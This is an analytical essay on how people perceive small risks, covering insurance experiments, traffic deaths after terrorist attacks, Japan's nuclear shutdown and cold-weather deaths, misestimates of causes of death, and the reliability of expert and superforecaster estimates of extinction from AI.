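The differences among these increases were not statistically significant. Telling people of a 5 per cent chance persuaded about as many of them as telling them of an 87 per cent chance. On the threshold account, most of the people who could be persuaded must have had thresholds between 1 and 5 per cent. They may also have discounted the larger numbers because the periods were so long. More than a quarter of those given the 200-year figure of 87 per cent still declined insurance in the first round, and a threshold of concern is unlikely to explain their refusal.

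The experiments do not establish that the longer period corrects people's mistakes. The insurance was fairly priced, so declining it was not an error for someone indifferent to risk. Restating the risk over 30 plays may also have misled some buyers. Next to a 26 per cent chance of losing $45, a payment of 45 cents looks like an extraordinary bargain, but it buys protection for only one play. Protection for all 30 would cost $13.50, exactly the expected loss over those plays. Participants also knew that they would play fewer than 25 rounds, so their actual risk was lower than the 30-play figure.

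Johnson, Hershey and colleagues (1993) found in *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions* that the description of an offer can lead people to make insurance choices that violate basic laws of probability. So people's response to a small risk depends partly on how it is presented. A yearly probability makes a lasting danger easy to dismiss, and a lifetime probability can make a cheap temporary precaution look better than it is.

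### One probability, opposite errors

The claim that people overweight small risks is therefore false as a general statement. It fits the average response in many experiments and the choices of many people who buy insurance, but not the participants who bid nothing to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing $40, or the homeowners who went uninsured even though they thought a flood had a 1 in 10 chance of striking that year.

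The same person can also make both errors at different times, ignoring the risk of a flood until one happens and then paying almost anything for cover. The small size of a risk is not enough to predict whether someone will exaggerate it. Better predictors are whether they have noticed the risk, how worried they are, what happened to them recently and whether they heard the odds for a short or a long period.

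This makes general advice about unlikely disasters risky. A campaign that tells people to worry less might help the neighbour who would pay $4,000 for $1,000 worth of cover, but it would not help the neighbour who has no insurance and might reassure him that he does not need any.

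## Behaviour after terrorist attacks and nuclear accidents

Avoiding a real danger often means accepting another. People who stop flying may drive, and a country that closes its nuclear reactors has to burn other fuels or use less electricity. Researchers have tried to count the deaths that these substitutions cause after a terrorist attack or a nuclear accident.

### Flights, miles and road deaths after September 2001

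In the best-known argument of this kind, the German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer proposed that the attacks of 11 September 2001 frightened Americans out of flying, and that some of those who drove instead died on the road. He first tested this on three months of data in *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004), then extended the analysis to 18 months in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (2006).

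Passengers flew 20 per cent fewer miles in October 2001 than a year earlier, 17 per cent fewer in November and 12 per cent fewer in December. Nobody recorded how many people drove instead, so Gigerenzer looked for a rise in driving that began after the attacks, faded later and was strongest on rural interstate highways, where much long-distance driving takes place.

| Period | Change in miles driven from a year earlier, all roads | Change on rural interstates |
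|---|---|---|
| January–August 2001 | +0.9% | +1.0% |
| October–December 2001 | +2.8% | +5.2% |
| January–March 2002 | +3.1% | +3.7% |
| April–September 2002 | +2.9% | +2.2% |
| October 2002–March 2003 | +0.5% | −0.2% |

To find out whether more people died, he averaged the number of fatal crashes in each calendar month from 1996 to 2000. These numbers had been stable, ranging from about 2,500 in February to 3,500 in August. In the first eight months of 2001, crashes ran only nine a month above the average, so he added nine to each month's baseline:

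excess crashes = crashes in the month − (1996–2000 average for that month + 9)

The excess was 317 fatal crashes for October to December 2001 and 1,188 for the next nine months, or 1,505 in all. At an average of 1.06 deaths per fatal crash, that gives 1,595 deaths, about six times the 256 passengers killed on the four hijacked planes.

Crashes were above the baseline in all 12 months and then returned to it, which would be surprising if nothing had changed. But the excess rose from an average of 106 crashes a month in late 2001 to 132 a month over the next nine months, while the extra driving on rural interstates was shrinking. If the excess came from people driving instead of flying, it should have been largest in the autumn, so the timing supports this explanation less than the total does.

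### Estimates from 353 deaths to 2,300

Other researchers got very different totals. Sivak and Flannagan (2004), in *Consequences for road traffic fatalities of the reduction in flying*, calculated the change in road deaths between the first eight months of 2000 and the same months of 2001, and projected that trend to the end of the year. Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, in *Driving fatalities after 9/11*, used a statistical model that adjusted for time trends, weather, road conditions and other factors.

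The Blalock estimate also changed between versions. It was 1,200 deaths in the Cornell Daily Sun's *Fear of Flying Leads to More Driving Deaths* (2005). One later summary gives 344 deaths a month in late 2001 and about 2,170 in total, while the version published in 2009 gives 327 a month and as many as 2,300 in total.

| Estimate | Extra deaths per month, late 2001 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Gigerenzer, 2004 | 118 | 353 in three months |
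| Gigerenzer, 2006 | 112 | 1,595 in 12 months |
| Sivak and Flannagan | 339 | 1,018 in three months |
| Blalock and colleagues, 2009 | 327 | up to 2,300 |

The highest estimate for the same three months is about three times the lowest. A modest difference in the expected number of deaths is enough to produce this gap. Sivak and Flannagan estimated 1,018 extra deaths, an increase of 9 per cent over the number they expected, which must have been about 11,300. Raising that number by 6 per cent would remove nearly 700 of the extra deaths.

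### Whether the people who died had switched from flying

Oliver Kuss objected that none of these totals shows why any particular person was on the road. In a comment also titled *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, he warned of the ecological fallacy, the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from data about groups. If frightened passengers had stayed at home while other people drove more for unrelated reasons, flights would still have fallen and road deaths would still have risen.

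The location of the deaths supports his doubt. The University of Michigan's *Roadway deaths up after 9/11 due largely to local driving* (2004) reports that local roads accounted for 45 per cent of the increase in Sivak and Flannagan's data. On rural interstates, people drove about 4 per cent more miles than expected, but deaths were only 1 per cent higher. Pedestrians and cyclists also made up a disproportionate share of the extra deaths. A family that drives from Boston to Chicago instead of flying will spend most of the journey on interstates, where there are few pedestrians.

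Some evidence points the other way. *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019) mentions an analysis by Jonathan Baron in which fatal crashes rose more among out-of-state drivers than among local ones, as one would expect if some of the out-of-state drivers would normally have flown.

In *Driving under the influence (of stress)* (2009), Su and four colleagues found no significant national rise in miles driven or in road deaths. Gigerenzer had treated a rise of just under 3 per cent in miles driven as unusual, but they calculated that the miles Americans drove had grown by an average of 2.91 per cent a year since 1970. Road deaths did rise significantly in the Northeast, where most of the attacks' victims had died, and so did fatal accidents involving a citation for alcohol or drugs. Su's team suggested instead that stress had made people near the attacks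 drive worse.

If they are right, fear killed people without leading them to choose a more dangerous way to travel. Someone who drinks and crashes on the way to work, for example, has not compared the odds of flying and driving. Discover's *Terrorism Linked to Traffic Accidents* describes similar evidence from Israel, where road deaths rose three days after an attack, and rose more when the attack had killed more people. Joshua Goldstein, one of the researchers, thinks people stay at home at first and then start driving again before they have recovered.

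However, the national result is weak evidence that driving did not increase. The test compared only nine monthly totals, three from each of three years, so it could easily have missed a real rise. The long-run average growth of 2.91 per cent is also a questionable baseline, because growth had slowed to 0.9 per cent in the months before the attacks.

Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer replied in 2012 with state-by-state data, which Ayton and colleagues summarise. In the last three months of 2001, the average monthly rise in driving was 27.2 miles per inhabitant, compared with 9.9 miles in the same months of the previous five years. Driving rose somewhat more in states closer to New York, but the length of a state's highways per inhabitant predicted the rise better, which suggests that frightened people drove more where driving was easy. Deaths rose most in the states where driving rose most,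 and proximity to New York did not predict deaths.

Both explanations are probably partly right. Deaths per mile driven also rose, by 4.2 per cent across the states and 10.7 per cent in the Northeast, and extra miles alone cannot explain that. In the 2009 version of the Blalock estimate, increased driving accounts for about 185 of the 327 extra deaths a month, leaving more than 40 per cent to other causes.

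Even the extra driving may not have come from dread. Airports introduced slow and unpleasant security checks after the attacks, and Garrick Blalock told The Cornell Daily Sun that people were either afraid to fly or discouraged by the hassle. *Excess Automobile Deaths as a Result of 9/11* (Schneier, 2013) quotes an estimate that the delays and costs of airport security led to 500 or more road deaths a year. A passenger who drives to avoid the queue has not misjudged the risk of terrorism. If dread played a part in those cases, it influenced the people who ordered the checks. Ayton and colleagues cite a calculation that the extra American spending on homeland security cost between $64 million and $600 million for each life it saved, when regulators usually accept $1 million to $10 million.

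It is therefore fair to conclude that Americans flew less, road deaths probably rose, and some of the increase came from people who would otherwise have flown. The estimate that fear of flying caused 1,595 deaths is much less certain.

### Madrid and London

On 11 March 2004, bombs on four commuter trains in Madrid killed 191 people. *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk*, a 2005 study by Alejandro López-Rousseau, found that Spaniards took fewer trains afterwards, though the drop was smaller than the drop in American air travel after the September 11 attacks and lasted only two months. Highway traffic and fatal crashes also fell in Spain, whereas both had risen in the United States, which suggests that dread of an attack does not generally push people into their cars.

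López-Rousseau suggested that Spain had less of a car culture and that decades of terrorism had made a single attack less shocking. Spain did have fewer cars, with 586 for every 1,000 people in 2004, compared with 808 in the United States in 2001. The effect of past terrorism is harder to test, because nobody measured how much dread people felt. In Israel, foreign tourists sharply reduced their hotel stays during the attacks of 2000 to 2003 while Israelis hardly did, but this may be partly because foreigners could go on holiday somewhere else.

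Londoners reacted differently again. After suicide bombers killed 52 people on three Underground trains and a bus in July 2005, Ayton and colleagues compared travel with projections from other years. Over the following nine months, people made 7.1 per cent fewer Underground journeys than projected, and there were 10.6 per cent more cyclists on main roads. In the second half of 2005, there were 214 (15.4 per cent) more cycling casualties than projected. Most were presumably injuries, since only about 16 London cyclists died in a typical year. Car casualties did not rise, probably because driving into central London was expensive and parking was scarce.

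In all three countries, people avoided whatever the terrorists had attacked. The harm this caused depended on their alternatives, so the number of deaths from avoidance is a poor measure of how frightened they were. Spaniards may have been as frightened as Americans and simply had safer alternatives.

### Electricity prices and cold weather in Japan

Fear of nuclear accidents can also do harm through government policy. After a tsunami caused a meltdown at the Fukushima Daiichi power plant in March 2011, Japan stopped all of its reactors within 14 months. Power companies burned more imported fossil fuel instead, which cost more and raised electricity prices. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) investigated whether people died because the higher prices led them to heat their homes less.

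The study used monthly data from Japan's 21 largest cities for 2007 to 2014. Electricity prices rose by different amounts in different regions, which made comparison possible. In Hokkaido, which had got 44 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power, the price rose by 33 per cent between January 2011 and December 2014. In Chugoku, where the nuclear share was 3 per cent, it rose by 15 per cent. The government controlled household prices and approved increases based on the companies' costs, so local demand was unlikely to have caused the differences.

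The estimate has three steps. First, a 10 per cent rise in price reduced electricity use by about 3 per cent after a two-month delay, which matches how Japanese households receive and pay their bills. Second, each hour below freezing raised a city's monthly death rate by 0.028 per cent compared with an hour at 15–19°C, so a full day below freezing raised it by about 0.67 per cent. Third, a 10 per cent rise in price made the cold deadlier, adding about 0.01 per cent to the death rate for every hour below freezing.

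Neidell and colleagues calculated that higher electricity prices caused 320 deaths a year in the 21 cities, or 1,280 from 2011 to 2014. These cities contain 28 per cent of Japan's population, so the national total would be more than 4,500 if everyone else responded in the same way. The evacuation around Fukushima led to an estimated 1,232 deaths, and one projection puts the eventual deaths from radiation at 130. Neidell and colleagues concluded that stopping the reactors had contributed to more deaths than the accident.

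That conclusion relies on the extrapolation, because the 1,280 deaths in the cities studied are slightly fewer than the 1,362 from the accident. The abstract of the later version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (2021), keeps the finding about cold weather but drops the comparison.

A more serious problem concerns hours that were cold but above freezing. Hours between 0 and 4°C also raised the death rate, and they were five times as common, at 882 a year against 173. If expensive electricity makes cold weather deadlier, it should do so in those hours too. The estimated effect there was negative, though not significantly different from zero, and the total of 1,280 leaves it out. The cities had roughly 25,000 deaths a month, and the average yearly price rise of 5.8 per cent is about 0.056 on the logarithmic scale that the researchers used. A rough calculation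 from their estimates then gives:

below 0°C: 173 × 0.108% × 0.056 × 25,000 ≈ 260 extra deaths a year

0 to 4°C: 882 × (−0.049%) × 0.056 × 25,000 ≈ 600 fewer deaths a year

The first line is reasonably close to the published figure of 320. The second line does not show that higher prices saved lives, because its margin of error is about 1,100 deaths in either direction. That margin is several times larger than the effect the researchers reported, so the data cannot establish how many people died from higher prices overall.

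*Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) found that campaigns urging Japanese people to save electricity after the accident raised the number of deaths, particularly on extremely hot days, because people used less air conditioning. Non-financial incentives explained most of the fall in electricity use. Neidell and colleagues found no significant effect of prices on deaths in hot weather. These results are compatible because an appeal to duty can persuade people to switch off an air conditioner even if the price does not. Together they suggest that Japan could have avoided some of the harm without restarting a reactor, by telling elderly people to keep their heating and cooling on.

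### The German phase-out

Germany also closed reactors after Fukushima. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha examine the consequences in *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*. Private costs fall on the people who produce and buy electricity, and external costs fall on others, such as those who breathe the smoke from a coal plant. The Japanese estimate of deaths from cold leaves out pollution, but Neidell and colleagues cite American evidence that particle pollution and infant deaths rose when reactors closed after the Three Mile Island accident.

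Any such estimate depends on what would have happened if the reactors had stayed open and on what replaces them. Coal makes the air dirtier, while wind and solar power keep it clean but may make electricity more expensive, as they would have in Japan in 2014, when they cost at least twice as much to generate as nuclear power. Attributing every closure to the fear that followed Fukushima would also overstate the effects of that fear, because Germany had first passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002.

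### How likely another disaster would have had to be

All of these studies estimate harm in hindsight. Ayton and colleagues point out that avoiding planes or trains would have looked much wiser if the attacks had continued, and terrorists did try again. Someone failed to blow up an American airliner in flight fourteen weeks after the September attacks, and four more bombs failed on London's transport network two weeks after the London bombings. Nobody deciding how to travel in October 2001 knew that there would be no second wave, and the later count of road deaths cannot show how likely they should have thought one was.

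It is possible, though, to work out how likely further attacks would have had to be to make driving the safer choice. At the 2023 rates, the chance of dying on a 500-mile car journey is about 1 in 380,000. Flying becomes equally dangerous when terrorists destroy about one flight in 380,000. If there are 25,000 flights a day, that means:

380,000 / 25,000 ≈ one plane every 15 days

Fearing more hijackings was not absurd the morning after terrorists hijacked four planes on 11 September 2001. The fear was much harder to justify the following summer, when Americans were still driving more than usual. But comparing only the chances of dying by plane and by car treats all deaths as equally bad. A traveller who thought dying in a hijacking was eight times as bad as dying in a car crash could reasonably drive if they expected terrorists to destroy one plane every four months. We cannot tell from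 travel records whether people had such a preference, misjudged the risk, or gave a small probability too much weight in their decision.

The same reasoning applies to reactors. Neidell and colleagues compared the deaths from the shutdown with those from an accident that had already happened, which no shutdown could prevent. The relevant comparison is with the accidents that the reactors might have had if they had kept running. Taking the national estimate of 4,500 deaths over four years at face value, the shutdown cost about 1,100 lives a year. Counting only deaths, it was worthwhile if:

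yearly chance of another accident × deaths it would cause > 1,100

To justify the shutdown, the yearly chance of another accident as deadly as Fukushima would have had to be about 80 per cent, and nobody believed it was that high. For an accident that killed 100,000 people, a chance of just over 1 per cent would have been enough. That is still high, but the meltdown had just given Japan a reason to distrust its earlier safety assessments. A short shutdown while engineers inspected the other plants is therefore easier to defend than one lasting years, because inspections could reduce the uncertainty while deaths from cold kept rising.

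## Numerical estimates of rare events and of extinction

Researchers can check people's estimates of a probability or death toll against records, where records exist. Giving an estimate does not involve a choice, so decision weights do not complicate the comparison as they do in gambling experiments. People's estimates for causes of death are badly and systematically wrong, and much of the pattern would appear even without fear.

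### Estimated deaths from 41 causes

For *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues recruited 74 people through a campus newspaper in Oregon and asked them how many Americans died each year from each of 41 causes. As a guide, the researchers told 40 of them that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year and the other 34 that electrocution killed 1,000. After dropping four people with extreme answers, they took the geometric mean of each group's estimates, which keeps a few enormous guesses from dominating the average.

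| Cause | Actual deaths per year | Estimate, motor vehicle group | Estimate, electrocution group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 463 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 64 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 | 627 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 333 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 3,691 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 4,737 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 |

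People overestimated most of the rare causes. Both groups underestimated every cause that killed more than 1,500 people a year, except where the researchers had supplied the figure. Estimates went from too high to too low at about 800 deaths a year in the motor vehicle group and, less clearly, at about 250 in the electrocution group. The motor vehicle group gave higher estimates than the electrocution group for 34 of the 41 causes, probably because it had started from a larger number.

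Fear doesn't explain this well. Both groups underestimated homicide deaths by more than half, even though homicide frightens people more than almost anything else on the list. Their estimates for lightning were roughly right.

Lichtenstein and colleagues saw a second pattern, and this one might involve fear. After allowing for the general tendency, they found that the estimates for floods, tornadoes, homicide and car accidents looked high, while those for asthma, diabetes and stroke looked low. They suspected that dramatic deaths were easier to remember and imagine, partly because newspapers covered them heavily. The local paper they studied reported homicides almost ten times as often as suicides, although suicide killed more people.

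Textbooks have repeated this second finding for decades, but the original paper did not test it statistically. Pachur (2024) tested it in *The perception of dramatic risks* by sorting the causes into 22 dramatic and 17 undramatic ones and comparing their ranks in people's estimates with their ranks in the death statistics. He then repeated the analysis on German and Swiss data that he had helped to collect. The media heavily overrepresented dramatic deaths in all three countries, but people reliably overestimated them only in the original American data. The three datasets combined favoured no difference between dramatic and undramatic causes.

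The replications had only 45 and 85 participants, and comparing ranks misses errors that leave the order unchanged. Even so, the evidence that vivid news coverage inflates people's estimates of death tolls is much weaker than its fame suggests. Pachur thinks people rely more on deaths among the people they know. People may also be thinking of something other than raw numbers, since Hakes and Viscusi describe earlier analyses in which beliefs about mortality depended strongly on how many years of life a cause of death takes and how relevant it is to the respondent's age group.

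### Estimates drawn towards the middle

Somebody who has no idea how many people die of botulism has to start somewhere, and the toll of a typical cause is a sensible place. Suppose the typical cause kills 1,000 people a year, and the person goes halfway from there to the true figure, counting in factors of ten:

log(estimate) = ½ × log(true number) + ½ × log(1,000)

- If the true number is 10, the estimate is 100.
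- If the true number is 1,000, the estimate is 1,000.
- If the true number is 100,000, the estimate is 10,000.

This person overestimates the rare cause tenfold and underestimates the common one tenfold, without fearing either. The method is sensible for someone with poor information, who will usually make smaller errors by staying near the typical value. It also explains why the supplied figure mattered, since lowering the starting point from 1,000 to 250 also lowers the point at which overestimates turn into underestimates.

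Random error can also make people overestimate small chances. *Coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events* describes a 1994 study by Erev and colleagues, in which people estimated their chances of success at a task that depended on how long a door stayed open. They overestimated small chances of both success and failure. Fear of failure might explain why they overestimated the chance of failure, but not why they overestimated the chance of success. A model that added random error to people's beliefs reproduced the overestimation.

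Mistakes matter most at the end of a scale. Suppose 100 people all believe that a disaster has a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening, or 0.01 per cent. Ninety-five of them write that down, and five slip and write 10 per cent. The average is:

(95 × 0.01% + 5 × 10%) / 100 ≈ 0.51%

Five careless answers have made the average about 50 times too high. Careless answers that are too low can't offset this, because nobody can answer less than zero. Somebody who writes 0 is only 0.01 percentage points too low, so it would take about 1,000 such people to cancel out one person who wrote 10.

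The median answer is still 0.01 per cent, which is a good reason to report medians. But a median does not correct an error that most people share. Someone who thinks in whole percentages has to choose between 0, which would mean the disaster is impossible, and 1, which is 100 times too high. If 51 of the 100 people choose 1, the median is 1 per cent.

The same random errors push estimates down when the right answer is near 100 per cent. If it is 97 per cent, there is far more room for error below it than above it. So random errors inflate estimates of extinction only if extinction is unlikely, and people who worry about AI dispute that it is unlikely.

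### Percentages and "1 in X"

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates and found how much the scale can affect estimates. It first asked for the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage. In a follow-up, it asked people from the same sample to fill in the X in a "1-in-X" chance after showing them ten examples. These ranged from a coin flip (1 in 2) to a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million), and included death by lightning (1 in 300,000).

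| Median estimate by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X" | First estimate divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction from AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Respondents don't seem to have held either set of beliefs before they were asked. The second set of answers implies that humanity is less likely to die out this century than a random baby is to become president, and probably few respondents had compared the two.

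The institute switched from percentages to odds and introduced examples with tiny probabilities at the same time, so it is unclear which change lowered the answers. People may use percentages mainly for things like elections and rain, and odds for things like lotteries. Or the tiny probabilities in the examples may have lowered the answers, just as the figure for electrocution did in 1978. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* suggested testing this by showing one group the tiny probabilities as percentages and another group "1 in X" examples that are all fairly likely.

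The ratio between the two estimates stayed similar when the format changed, with extinction from any cause judged 2.5 times as likely as extinction from AI in the first set of answers and twice as likely in the second. *Judged Lethality* (Fischhoff and MacGregor, 1983) reported a similar pattern for the lethality of various causes of death, using four equivalent formats. People ranked the causes in much the same order each time, and that order was fairly close to the one in public health statistics, but their numbers varied enormously. A survey may therefore show fairly well which dangers people think are more likely, yet be almost useless for learning how likely they think any of them is.

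Question format affects experts too. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, asked some questions in two logically equivalent ways. One version asked for the year by which an event would have a given chance of happening, such as 50 per cent, and the other asked for the chance that it would happen by a given year. The wording affected the answers to every prediction question. However, those questions were about timing, and nobody in the institute's study put the "1 in X" question to experts. One of the institute's employees, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect on experts because most already had considered views. A reader replied that a "smaller" effect could still be large. If the change of format lowered an estimate of 0.38 per cent by a factor of only 1,000, it would become about 1 in 260,000.

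Format also affects people who read probabilities rather than state them, but in the opposite direction. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally find "5 per cent" less alarming than "1 in 20". It recommends frequencies for probabilities below 1 per cent, and advises against comparing risks written as "1 in X" because the denominators differ. Writing every risk as a number out of 10 million would follow both recommendations, but the risk itself would still have to be estimated.

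*Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* lists better ways of eliciting low probabilities among the institute's research aims after its tournament on existential risk. The institute still described such methods as forthcoming when it published its first accuracy results, some time after July 2025.

One reason to doubt the lowest answers is that the analysis behind a tiny probability may be wrong. Holdren made this point about reactors, and Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) make it about catastrophes in general in *Probing the Improbable*. If an estimate of 1 in 30 million has even a 1-in-1,000 chance of resting on a flawed argument, and the risk in that case is 1 per cent, the overall risk is about 1 in 100,000.

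### The 2022 extinction tournament

The institute's main source of estimates was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, or XPT, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either experts on AI, nuclear war, disease and other dangers, or *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about events up to about two years away. They gave probabilities, explained their reasons and tried to change each other's minds, and some could earn bonuses for being persuasive.

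| Median estimate by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the AI experts' median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters', and that four months of argument hardly changed the gap. The AI experts also disagreed among themselves. A quarter of them put the risk at 0.25 per cent or lower and another quarter at 12 per cent or higher.

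People who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high ones for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons too, so part of the disagreement was probably about how dangerous the world is in general. Recruitment may have widened the gap. About 42 per cent of the experts and 9 per cent of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about extinction. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have taken the subject more seriously than those who left. These differences don't show which group's estimates were more accurate.

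A few participants answered exactly zero. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* examines four of the extinction questions, and superforecasters gave at least two-thirds of the zeros on each. Someone who literally means zero thinks that no evidence could ever make extinction possible. These participants more likely meant "too small to bother with", so rounding probably lowered some answers, and it may have raised others.

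The forecasts ran to 2100 and could not yet be checked, so the organisers also asked participants to predict each other's forecasts. The best predictors gave much lower estimates of extinction risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the best fifth of superforecasters on this task put the total risk at 0.4 per cent and the worst fifth at 7 per cent. Among experts, the figures were 1.1 and 32 per cent. The paper suggests that good predictors understood their opponents' arguments better, which would be a reason to trust them.

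Another possible explanation is that people often assume others think as they do. Most participants gave low estimates, so this assumption would have led those with low estimates to predict the others' answers well, and those who thought extinction 30 per cent likely to predict them badly. The same result would have appeared if the minority had been right about the risk.

### The first results

When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. AI had improved faster than either group expected. The table shows the average probability each group had assigned to AI's actual results on three tests and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

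| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both were too optimistic about green technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, but neither beat a simple forecast that nothing would change, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen.

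It would be easy to conclude that people who underestimated AI progress must have underestimated extinction as well, but this depends on why their estimates of extinction were low. An estimate for AI can be split in two:

chance of extinction = chance that AI powerful enough to cause it arrives by 2100 × chance of extinction if it does

Suppose a superforecaster had put the chance that powerful AI would arrive at 30 per cent and now puts it at 90. If nothing else changes, their estimate of extinction should triple. But a superforecaster who was already 90 per cent sure can raise their estimate of extinction by at most a ninth, however fast AI progresses. That person's estimate was low because they expected people to survive powerful AI, and an AI's gold medal in mathematics is weak evidence about whether they would.

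### Short-term accuracy and long-term risk

The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risk. If accurate forecasters had given consistently higher or lower estimates of extinction than inaccurate ones, that would have been some reason to follow them.

A clear correlation would also have been hard to interpret, because the usual scores are very insensitive to errors about tiny probabilities. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, penalises a forecast like this:

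penalty = (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not

Suppose a disaster has a 1 in a million chance of happening. Anna estimates the chance at 1 per cent, and Ben estimates it at 1 in a million. If the disaster does not happen, Anna's squared-error penalty is 0.01², or 0.0001, and Ben's is practically zero. They also forecast an election, and Anna gives the eventual winner a 60 per cent chance while Ben gives 50 per cent. Anna's penalty is 0.16 and Ben's is 0.25. Her advantage of 0.09 on this one election offsets the penalties from 900 forecasts in which she exaggerated the chance of a disaster by a factor of 10,000.

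In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, one of whom never gives a forecast below 1 per cent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be confident of telling the two apart by their Brier scores, or about a hundred million using the logarithmic score, another common measure. They conclude that no one can detect a habit of exaggerating the probability of rare events.

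An examiner can check whether a forecaster exaggerates small probabilities by looking at the rare events separately. If a forecaster gives each of 300 unrelated events a 1 per cent chance and none of them happens, that is reasonable evidence of exaggeration, because the chance of such a run would be 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent, if the forecasts were accurate. Smaller probabilities require many more events, about 30,000 to detect exaggeration in forecasts of 1 in 10,000 when the true probability is far lower. No such collection of similar cases exists for human extinction, so this method cannot show whether forecasts of it are exaggerated.

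When the writer Nassim Taleb and colleagues criticised forecasting tournaments as a way to assess extreme events, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) replied that this had never been the goal. The superforecasting programme was meant to help intelligence analysts make better probability judgements, so it needed questions that would soon have answers. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, also accept that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to forecasting extinction, since feedback comes slowly and good substitutes for it are hard to find.

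### Narayanan and Kapoor's case

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using extinction forecasts, though not to forecasting as an academic exercise. They argue that a government that restricts what people may do, for instance by banning the open release of AI models, owes those people a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a forecast can't provide one unless someone can explain where the number came from.

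They think it could come from only three places. A forecaster can count similar past cases, as a car insurer does, but there are no cases similar to extinction by AI. Comparisons with the industrial revolution or the extinction of animals give no evidence about whether people can build a superintelligent machine or keep control of it. A forecaster can also work from a theory. This works for asteroids because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and physics connects them with large ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The only remaining source is personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". The reasons participants wrote in the 2022 tournament were mostly informal speculation of this kind.

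They also think the estimates are probably too high. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. In some circles, a high estimate has become a way to show commitment. They argue that the logarithmic score also pushes estimates up, because it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens. An unsure forecaster therefore has good reason to answer near the top of their range.

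This last argument is weaker than the others. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 2 per cent or 1 in a million. The average is about 1 per cent, which is half the higher figure and 10,000 times the lower one. But 1 per cent is the right probability to use when calculating an expected loss, so a forecaster who reports it is not exaggerating the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise in a footnote that the score rewards people for reporting the average, though they think the median might be closer to what we mean by a true belief.

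A reader made the best short reply to Narayanan and Kapoor in the comments, asking whether uncertainty also counts against low estimates of the risk. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can say that it is small. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked whether policies should also do some good if the risk is high.

The reply gains force because a government cannot avoid acting on some probability. Suppose a restriction on AI would do as much harm as 100,000 deaths, and would halve the chance of an event that would kill 8 billion people. It is worth having if:

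½ × chance of the event × 8 billion > 100,000

This is true whenever the chance is above 1 in 40,000. A government that rejects the restriction is acting as if the chance were lower, and it has no more evidence for that than for a chance of 10 per cent.

Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the calculation above starts from a false premise, because they think restrictions on AI would make catastrophe more likely. They also compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which the promise of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely God's existence is. A government that reasoned this way would have to act whenever someone described a large enough disaster, however improbable. The claim about restrictions may be right, but it is itself a prediction about AI risk with no past cases or theory to support it. The comparison with Pascal's wager raises a real difficulty,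 though it is much more serious for a chance of 1 in a trillion than for the 0.38 per cent that the less worried group in the tournament settled on.

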